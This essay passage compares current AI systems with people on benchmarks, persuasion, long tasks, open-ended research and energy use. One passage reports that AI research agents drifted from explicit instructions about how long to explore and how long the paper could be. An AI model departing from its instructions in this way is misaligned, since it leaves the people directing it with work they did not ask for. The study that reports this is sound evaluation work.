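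The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games describes the panel as a whole, not the average person. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, on the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

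These figures also suggest that a typical participant would score at most 67% on the five public games that exactly ten people played. That would be the players' average if they had wasted no actions on the levels they completed. The private games that the foundation uses to test AI models are harder.

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 55 private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels,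 and about half as many on average.

The higher score can fairly be compared with people's, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but it can't be compared with other models' scores in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about the 7.8% score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and that, with its reasoning preserved, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A low score can therefore reflect how the test is set up as well as what the system can do.

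Even Astra's lower score may be better than a typical participant's. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

Training also complicates the comparison, because a model that has practised on many similar puzzles has less left to work out. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although nobody had told it the code. The foundation concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training data. This doesn't mean that the model had memorized the answers, since the official test puzzles are private.

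Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. It may have benefited in this way, because Anthropic developed it after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of game, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

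Training a model for a test makes its score weaker evidence that it could learn something quite different, but the model can still be better than people at the task itself. The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Mathematics and persuasion

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, tests advanced mathematics. Its hardest problems, called Tier 4, are at research level. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of them, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports as 98%. Few mathematicians, if any, could come close, because the problems span many specialized fields. In 2025 Epoch gave questions from the easier tiers to eight teams of mathematics students and specialists, who had internet access and four and a half hours. The average team solved about 19%, and all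 the teams together solved about 35%. Astra would probably outscore any individual mathematician, but its result doesn't show that it surpasses the profession as a whole, because mathematicians wrote the problems and knew the answers.

To test AI systems on persuasion, researchers sought out strong human opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

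| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 online workers, chosen by a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Afterwards, 43 of them practised with the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

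The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This resembles Bostrom's speed superintelligence on a small scale, since the AI could make far more claims in a text conversation but didn't argue better, word for word, than the best debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

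Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The experiments covered only text conversations between strangers, so they don't show how AI would compare with a politician giving a speech or a friend giving advice.

These results rule out a general ceiling at the human level in persuasion by text and in solving difficult mathematical problems. They don't show that one system surpasses people at everything; the persuasion experiments, for example, used older models than Astra. But all of these models are general-purpose, unlike specialized systems such as AlphaGo, and Astra did extremely well at both the games and the mathematics.

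### Longer tasks and reliability

The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. A model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in minutes.

To find the horizon, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

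$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

- $p(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$.
- $h$ is the 50% horizon, because $p = 1/2$ when $t = h$.
- $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. METR found that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply that $\beta$ is about 0.58. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes.

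The best-known recent result is METR's 2026 estimate of 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR cautions that measurements this high are noisy, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* notes. They are noisy because METR can locate the curve only if the model fails some of the tasks. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours for it, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Without longer tasks, METR can tell that such a model is better than its predecessors but not by how much.

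The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the graph covers only software tasks and doesn't show that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He is right that a 50% horizon doesn't show reliability, but people fail at long tasks too, so a fair comparison would also need their success rate.

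Consistency is a problem even on short questions. Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* that Google DeepMind introduced a test in November 2026 of whether models answer simple questions consistently when someone repeats or slightly changes them.

The tasks are also less messy than most real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also considers the group of people who provided the human times too small and unrepresentative. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that completes long programming tasks can clearly do something useful, but a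 horizon of several hours doesn't mean the model could take over any job of that length.

Data from inside AI companies supports the narrower criticism. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work in 2026. By Naam's calculation, their models reached 80% success only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's results would give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because an expert who knows a project may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. But the gap is large enough to suggest that success on well-defined tasks doesn't carry over fully to ordinary work.

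### Open-ended research

Research is a particularly useful case because only some of it can be scored automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research that can't be scored this way. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing credit. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the agents wrote.

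The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' judgment was much worse than their engineering. They started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours because of results from small, weak experiments. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

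Lack of money or time doesn't explain these failures, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had their own way of answering the question, knew that an AI had written them. The human baseline is also extremely high. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of the papers people submit, and most adults couldn't have done even the engineering. So the study shows that the agents fell short of successful researchers, but it doesn't show that they fall short of typical people.

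METR has also compared agents with experts on research that has a clear score. In a public project called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR estimated the budget above which people get more improvement for their money than AI agents do. For six models, the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The human figures are uncertain because METR based them on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved.

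AI can nevertheless speed up researchers who remain in charge. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, probably mostly because of AI assistance. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that, because its measure uses tasks that are easy to check, it may exaggerate the real gain. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research advanced mainly with AI help rather than through fully autonomous AI work. That fits the results of Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents could carry out experiments but needed someone to judge which were worth doing.

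### Physical work and learning on the job

All of these tests take place on a computer, so they leave out physical work such as cooking, nursing and plumbing. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 tested control software for a simulated household robot on 50 chores, and the winning entry scored only 26%, even with credit for partly finished chores. People had completed the chores many times by steering the same simulated robot to provide training examples, so the robot's body wasn't the main obstacle. The result shows that doing what most people find easy can require far more than skill at mathematics or conversation, though robotics is advancing quickly and the gap may have narrowed since.

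Current systems are also weak at learning over long periods. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can keep notes or reread earlier text, and the gap between Astra's two scores shows how much such memory can matter. But people finish or abandon an ARC-AGI-3 game within half an hour, so the scores don't measure the kind of learning a new employee does over months from colleagues and mistakes.

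After a few days, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. AI reviewers gave them many rounds of critical feedback and identified several of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to their existing results instead of changing their approach.

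## Energy limits calculated from physics and brain simulations

People who raise the energy objection often accept that a machine could in principle think as well as a person, but argue that it would need far more power than anyone could supply. A brain runs on about 10 to 20 watts, and they calculate that a computer would need billions or trillions of times as much to do the same work.

### Forty doublings

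The physicist Lawrence Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts with the technology of the time. That was at least half of all the power humanity used. He put the brain at 10 watts, a trillion times less, and asked how long computers would take to close the gap:

$$t = d \, \log_2 \frac{P_1}{P_2}$$

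- $d$ is the time computers take to double their efficiency, which Krauss put at about three years.
- $P_1$ is the power the computer needs now, 10^13 watts.
- $P_2$ is the power it should need in the end, 10 watts.

The ratio is 10^12, which takes about 40 doublings, so the answer is 120 years.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, replied that efficiency doubles every 1.57 years. At that rate, 40 doublings take about 63 years, which moves Krauss's date from 2135 to 2078. But the faster rate comes from an earlier period. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite doubling times of 1.5 years up to 2000 and 2.7 years since then. At 2.7 years per doubling, 40 doublings take 108 years, so Krauss's estimate is closer to the recent trend than Sandberg's.

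Conventional chips can't keep improving for that long either. Ho and his co-authors estimated the least energy that CMOS chips, the kind in nearly all computers, could use to switch transistors and charge wires, and lose through leaking current. Their central estimate is that these chips could become about 200 times as efficient as they were in 2023, which is fewer than eight doublings. Krauss himself thought 40 doublings extremely unlikely unless computers changed in some essential way, and he seems to be right.

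The starting figure of 10 terawatts is much weaker. Krauss doesn't explain it, so Sandberg worked backwards from the average computer in use at the time, which used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts would power 4×10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of what a brain does. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second and draws up to 700 watts, so about 400,000 of them would reach Krauss's implied total on 280 megawatts. The comparison favors the H100, because its operations are low-precision and Sandberg's average included many old machines. Still, the 10-terawatt figure is not a physical limit, since a change of hardware can reduce it by a factor of 36,000.

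The wait also depends on the power target. Krauss calculated when a computer could think on 10 watts, but a company with a 10-megawatt data centre wouldn't have to wait that long. Going from 10 terawatts to 10 megawatts takes 20 doublings in efficiency, half as many as going to 10 watts. Apart from such logistical challenges, Krauss saw no obstacle in principle to a self-aware machine.

### A power budget for superintelligence

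Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a far larger number. They calculate the power a superintelligence would need as

$$E_{\text{ASI}} = E_{\text{brain}} \times f \times G \times s$$

- $E_{\text{brain}}$ is the power of one human brain, 12 watts.
- $f$ is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. They put it at 2.7×10^13.
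- $G$ is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match.
- $s$ is the margin by which it has to beat them. They choose 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The machine would need 12 × 2.7×10^13 × 3, or 9.7×10^14 watts, to exceed one person, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022. It would need 7.8×10^24 watts, about 2% of the output of the Sun, to exceed all eight billion people together.

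Most of the one-person figure comes from $f$, which Stiefel and Coggan took from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. They derived it in four steps:

1. The project's computer drew 270 kilowatts while it simulated 10 million neurons of mouse cortex.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one would take 2.7 gigawatts.
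3. Dividing by the brain's 12 watts gives the relative efficiency, which they print as 9×10^8.
4. The computer needed over eight hours to simulate one second, so it ran about 30,000 times too slowly. Multiplying by 30,000 gives 2.7×10^13.

The third step contains an arithmetic error, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25×10^8. Another figure in their article confirms the correction. They estimate that simulating one second of human thought takes 7.7×10^13 joules, and a real brain uses 12 joules in a second. The ratio is 6.4×10^12, about a quarter of the printed $f$. After the correction, a machine that exceeded one person would need about 2.4×10^14 watts. That is still 200 times American capacity, so the correction alone doesn't make the machine feasible.

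The brain's own power use has no effect on this result, because Stiefel and Coggan divide the simulation's power by 12 watts to get $f$, then multiply by 12 watts again in the equation. Their result is the power needed to run a Blue Brain simulation at full speed, multiplied by $G$ and $s$. It applies to a superintelligence only if the superintelligence has to do that much computing.

They agree that a machine need not copy every biological detail and that a less exact version might need a thousandth of the power, but they say this would only reduce the problem. With the corrected arithmetic, that saving brings the machine that beats one person down to about 240 gigawatts, a fifth of American generating capacity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it would cost about $24 million an hour, which is an absurd amount to spend on one mind, but a large country could generate the power. Their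 claim that any reasonable assumptions put the demand orders of magnitude beyond such a country is therefore wrong for this machine, though it holds for one that has to match the computing of all humanity.

Their case depends on the premise that equal intelligence requires equal computation, however a machine is built. They compare it to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. But the cart's weight and the road's friction determine that work, and nothing similar determines the number of steps needed to solve a problem. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions. The formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one division.

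Stiefel and Coggan reject such shortcuts as a route to general intelligence because, they argue, clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable. This was easier to defend in 2023, before GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems and worked out unfamiliar games without simulating ion channels. They gave building a footpath as an example of a job beyond the AI of the time, and AI's continuing weakness at physical work lends their view some support. But that weakness doesn't show that AI needs to simulate the chemistry of neurons. Stiefel and Coggan don't think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that engineers might eventually build it from organic molecules.

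### How much computation thinking takes

Sandberg had already disputed this premise in his reply to Krauss. A person takes about an hour to sort or add up a list of 1,000 numbers, and a computer takes microseconds. A 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour. A 100-watt processor that finishes in 10 microseconds uses a thousandth of a joule, so the computer is about 70 million times *more* efficient than the brain at this task. No single value of $f$ can fit both this task and the Blue Brain simulation.

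Sandberg's explanation is that people do arithmetic at a high level of the mind, where each step takes about a second and uses a great many neurons, while a computer works on a compact representation of the numbers. He suggests, without claiming to know, that other kinds of thinking might also need only the higher-level steps and not the billions of neural firings underneath. He thinks nobody can say how much computation thinking requires until somebody understands intelligence, and that the brain shows only that a system with its efficiency can exist.

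The amount of computation needed to simulate neurons depends on the model. Eugene Izhikevich devised one that takes about a hundredth as many operations as the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made the most thorough attempt at an overall estimate. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- counting the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do;
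- taking a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, such as the retina, and scaling up;
- using the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper bound;
- using the amount of communication inside the brain as a guide.

Carlsmith gives the first method the most weight. Its simplest version multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by how often each one receives a signal and by the operations each signal requires. With 10^14 synapses, one signal every ten seconds and one operation per signal, the total is 10^13 operations per second. With 10^15 synapses, one signal per second and 100 operations per signal, it is 10^17. He finds that range plausible. The table converts his figures into the power that H100 chips would draw, with electricity priced at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

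| Operations per second | Carlsmith's judgment | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of the plausible range | 7 W | Under 0.1 cents |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough | 700 W | 7 cents |
| 10^17 | High end of the plausible range | 70 kW | $7 |
| 10^21 | Less than a 10% chance that more is required | 700 MW | $70,000 |

Scaling the Blue Brain simulation up to a human brain and running it at full speed would take about 4×10^23 operations per second, roughly 400 times the highest figure in the table.

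Carlsmith warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on any of this. His numbers also cover only arithmetic. A computer also needs enough memory, with fast enough access to it, to keep its processors busy, and the right software, which may be very hard to create. Training a system takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture and about a billion times as many during training.

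### The Landauer limit

Physics does set a minimum energy for one step in ordinary computing, the erasure of a bit. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961. Suppose a memory stores one bit as the position of a single gas molecule in a box, with the left half meaning 0 and the right half meaning 1. Erasing the bit means putting the molecule in the left half wherever it started. One way is to remove the partition and push a piston in from the right until only the left half remains. At a steady temperature, a single molecule in a volume $v$ exerts a pressure of $kT/v$, so the work is

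$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2$$

- $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin.
- $T$ is the absolute temperature.
- $V$ is the volume of the box.

The molecule has no more energy at the end than at the start, so all the work leaves as heat. A method that used less work on average would violate the second law of thermodynamics. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is 1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3.0×10^-21 joules.

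Sandberg gives 1.3×10^-21 joules as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but this figure comes from using a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one. With the correct value, a 20-watt system can erase at most 6.7×10^21 bits per second, less than half of his 1.6×10^22.

This is the most a brain could do with 20 watts if it worked by erasing bits, but the actual number of erasures is much harder to estimate. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates that the brain performs at most 6.24×10^18 operations per second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits, as if it combined two 64-bit numbers. That would require at least 2.37 watts. The brain spends only about 3 watts on computing and communicating, so it would be almost perfectly efficient. But nobody has shown that neurons erase close to 128 bits per operation, and if they erase only one, the minimum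 falls to 0.02 watts.

Sandberg's own estimate is far lower. In one mathematical model of neural networks, each spike loses about one bit of information. With 10^11 neurons that each fire about once a second, the minimum power is 3×10^-10 watts, and the brain uses nearly 70 billion times that. We can't tell from these estimates how close the brain is to the limit, because they differ mainly in their definitions of an erasure.

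Even an ideal conventional computer probably couldn't simulate a brain on the brain's own 20 watts if it had to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for every synapse. At that power, the limit allows about 8.4 million erasures per second for each of the brain's roughly 8×10^14 synapses. The equations take 1.2 million operations per second per synapse, which leaves seven erasures per operation. Ordinary arithmetic with several digits of precision would quickly use those up. With 20 kilowatts, the computer would have 7,000 erasures per operation.

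Two ways around the limit have drawbacks. Reversible computers would avoid erasing bits, but nobody has built a practical one. Sandberg suggests cooling the machine, since the limit is proportional to temperature. But on Earth, even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy the cold computer saved, because it has to pump heat into warmer surroundings. Cooling would help in deep space, where the surroundings are already cold.

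Current machines are far from these limits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on Landauer's scale "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". An H100 GPU uses about 7×10^-13 joules per operation, more than 200 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, although each operation erases many bits.

*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* bases its objection on this limit, but its assumed price of one euro for 10^22 operations is a projection from existing technology. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a euro buys 3.6×10^7 joules, so each operation would use over a million times the energy of the Landauer limit. Even at this price, human-level intelligence would be cheap to run. A machine performing Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second would draw 3.6 watts and use a euro's worth of electricity every four months.

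### Are brains near the limit for their kind of hardware?

The forum writer Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's energy efficiency is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for ordinary, irreversible hardware. If he is right, engineers who match the brain's efficiency will have little room left to improve on it.

Cannell says that a switch using only the Landauer limit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, would be wrong almost half the time because heat constantly jostles it. At 0.1 electronvolts it would still be wrong about 1% of the time, so he takes 1 electronvolt as the energy needed for a reliable bit. He then treats a wire as a row of segments a nanometre long, each of which uses at least that much energy to pass a bit along. On this basis, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt for reliable signals. He estimates that synapses need up to another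 watt, since he thinks they do the equivalent of 8-bit multiplication with about 100,000 charged particles each time. The total isn't far below the 10 watts he attributes to the brain.

A critic writing as DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but the laws of physics allow a machine to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally requires a minimum of about 0.32 electronvolts, while the synapse in Cannell's estimate uses about 6,000. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy, so there is no minimum energy for moving a bit.

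Cannell answered that existing computers and brains dissipate the energy he counts, and that he was writing about such machines. He conceded that he should have said "limits for conventional computation". His claim is therefore about engineering, and a new invention could overturn it.

Cannell's model of wires has problems even for conventional machines. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a contest for the best technical arguments about his post. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, pointed out that when the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises, the whole wire rises with it, so no segment copies a bit from its neighbour. Another prizewinning argument used a coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt goes in at 5 gigahertz, about 0.9 watts turns to heat, while the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second. The cable therefore loses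 about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far below the 10 that Cannell gave as a theoretical minimum. A real physical minimum would apply to the cable as well as to the wires on a chip, even though the cable is too thick to replace them. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, became much more sceptical of them, though he still thought many of the design trade-offs in the post were sensible.

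Even if Cannell's argument were entirely correct, it would not limit machines to the human level. He estimates that holding a brain-sized model in memory would take about 1,000 graphics processors, which could then run about 1,000 copies at once, using around 1 kilowatt per copy. He also calculates that a brain-like circuit running a million times faster than a brain would draw about 10 megawatts. It would use no more energy per thought than a brain, because it would finish each thought a million times sooner. He sees heat as the difficulty, since a brain-sized circuit drawing 10 megawatts would become hotter than the surface of the Sun. A larger machine would be easier to cool, though its signals would have further to travel.

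Cannell treats the brain's efficiency as important for predicting when AGI will arrive. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* replied that the first step is to find algorithms as capable as the brain's, rather than to build hardware as efficient. Either could come first, since someone who knew the right algorithm could run it on inefficient hardware.

### The energy to raise a person

A participant in the discussion below *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* claimed that training an intelligence with an IQ of 200 takes at most 3 megawatt-hours, because there are 20-year-olds with that IQ and their brains have used about that much. The energy figure is about right, since a brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses 3.5 megawatt-hours. The IQ of 200 is doubtful, because on the usual scale fewer than one person in ten billion would have one, but the argument works as well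 with any brilliant 20-year-old.

The participant put the cost of the energy at $30 or less, which implies electricity at a cent per kilowatt-hour. At 10 cents, the energy would cost $350. A brain also needs a body to grow up, and at 100 watts for the whole person, the total is 17.5 megawatt-hours, or $1,750. All of these amounts are tiny compared with the cost of developing an AI system.

Someone objected that a child doesn't start from nothing. Each person begins with about 700 megabytes of DNA, which evolved over millions of years. A 20-year-old's intelligence comes partly from that DNA, and nobody knows how much comes from the 20 years of learning.

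The participant replied that 700 megabytes is 5.6 billion bits, and that writing them at 10^-21 joules each takes about 6 trillionths of a joule. At the correct Landauer limit, it would take about 17 trillionths. Evolution probably used many exajoules to find the sequence, but that doesn't affect the energy physically required for an intelligent system to exist. "Many exajoules" is a large understatement, since photosynthesis alone captures roughly 3,000 exajoules a year.

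Each of them is right about a different question. If engineers already had the right 700 megabytes, or an equivalent design, physics would not require them to spend the energy of evolution again, so the exchange supports physical feasibility. But writing down a design takes little energy only for someone who knows what to write. Finding one will take engineers somewhere between a few megawatt-hours and the energy needed to repeat evolution, a range too wide to be useful.

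The 3.5 megawatt-hours is therefore not a fair target for training a machine from scratch. The energy used to train a machine also isn't directly comparable with the energy one person uses while learning, because copies of a trained model don't have to learn everything again.

### Efficiency and ability

A machine can be much less efficient than a brain and still be better at thinking. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) overlooks this. It compares the megawatts used to train a language model with the brain's 20 watts, finds a gap of 10^5, and concludes that scaling up current designs is not the path to AGI. But 10^5 times the brain's power is 2 megawatts, which costs about $200 an hour in electricity. A machine that could find a cure for a disease would be worth that much to run.

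Whether an efficiency gap makes a machine too expensive to run depends on the work it does. One commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* wrote that a computer with the brain's ability could be 10,000 times less efficient than the brain and still have electricity bills below the minimum wage in many countries. Such a machine would draw 200 kilowatts and cost $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is well above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, so the claim holds only where power is cheaper or wages are higher. With a gap of 1,000, the bill would be $2 an hour. With Krauss's gap of 10^12, it would be at least a billion dollars an hour.

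Whether the energy objection works therefore depends on the size of the gap. It succeeds against a human-level machine only if thinking requires something like the Blue Brain simulation. If Carlsmith's range is right, chips from 2022 are already efficient enough to do the arithmetic at a cost comparable to wages or far lower. Conventional chips might eventually match the brain's efficiency. At the limit Ho and colleagues estimate, 20 watts would power about 9×10^16 four-bit operations per second, close to the top of Carlsmith's range.

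Efficiency matters more where power or weight is limited. A household robot can't carry a 70-kilowatt computer. In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, Hein and Baxter (2018) estimated that a spacecraft with the computing power of a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons in the 2050s. Efficiency also limits how many AGIs could run at once. According to a comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the world produces under 5 terawatts of power, enough for 250 million AGIs at 20 kilowatts each if people used power for nothing else.

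None of these calculations shows how much more power a system would need to go from the human level to well above it. *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* imagines an AGI that scores 200 points on an intelligence scale and draws 1 kilowatt, and suggests that a few more points might take ten times the power. The reasons for expecting such a steep curve are partly sound, since faster processors use disproportionately more power and most jobs don't divide neatly among many machines. But the numbers are invented, and even on this curve, builders could increase the power tenfold four times before exceeding 10 megawatts, making the machine a little more intelligent each time.

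## Measured energy use and the supply of power

By the calculations above, a human-level machine might need anything from a few watts to hundreds of gigawatts. Measurements can't settle how much power it would need, because there is no machine that people agree is human-level, but they do show how much electricity current systems use on work that people also do.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, and projects about 945 for 2030. Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each draw 160 gigawatts, or about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year. Data centres therefore use about a third as much energy as all human brains, and will use about two thirds as much in 2030 if the projection is right. Only part of this energy is for AI, because data centres also stream video, store email and process card payments.

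All human brains together use power equal to only about 5% of the world's electricity use. If machines were as efficient as brains, power would hardly limit them.

In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. That is enough power for 47 million human brains at 20 watts each, or 9.5 million whole people at 100 watts each. But power alone doesn't measure how much useful thinking the site or the people would do, so measurements of particular tasks are more informative.

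### Energy per task

Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and a share for idle machines. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, so a person who takes longer than that to write the same reply uses more energy. However, Google chose which figure to publish, and a median gives little indication of how much energy the longest and most demanding requests use.

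In an academic study of harder tasks, *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a server with two Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs). They recorded the power drawn by the whole server and by its parts. The table converts their results into the time a 20-watt brain could run on the same energy.

| Task | Energy | Equivalent brain time |
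|---|---|---|
| A problem from MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 15 Wh | 45 minutes |
| A problem from the AIME, a harder competition | 87 Wh | 4.4 hours |
| A software repair from SWE-bench Verified | 830 Wh | 42 hours |

People don't take that long. AIME contestants get three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, and a brain uses 4 watt-hours in that time. Reviewers hired by OpenAI judged that about nine in ten of the software repairs would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. In an hour, the engineer's brain uses 20 watt-hours and the whole body about 100. The machine therefore used about 40 times as much energy as the brain, or eight times as much as the body. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity cost about 8 cents.

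The server used so much energy partly because it handled one request at a time. To produce each token, a word or piece of a word, it had to read the model's parameters from memory. When several users share the server, it can read the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. Luo and colleagues measured 29.8 joules per token on the AIME problems, but 0.92 joules when the server was handling up to about 20 ordinary conversations at once. At the lower rate, an AIME problem would take 2.7 watt-hours, less than the contestant's brain uses. This estimate is optimistic because long chains of reasoning take up more memory, which leaves room for fewer users.

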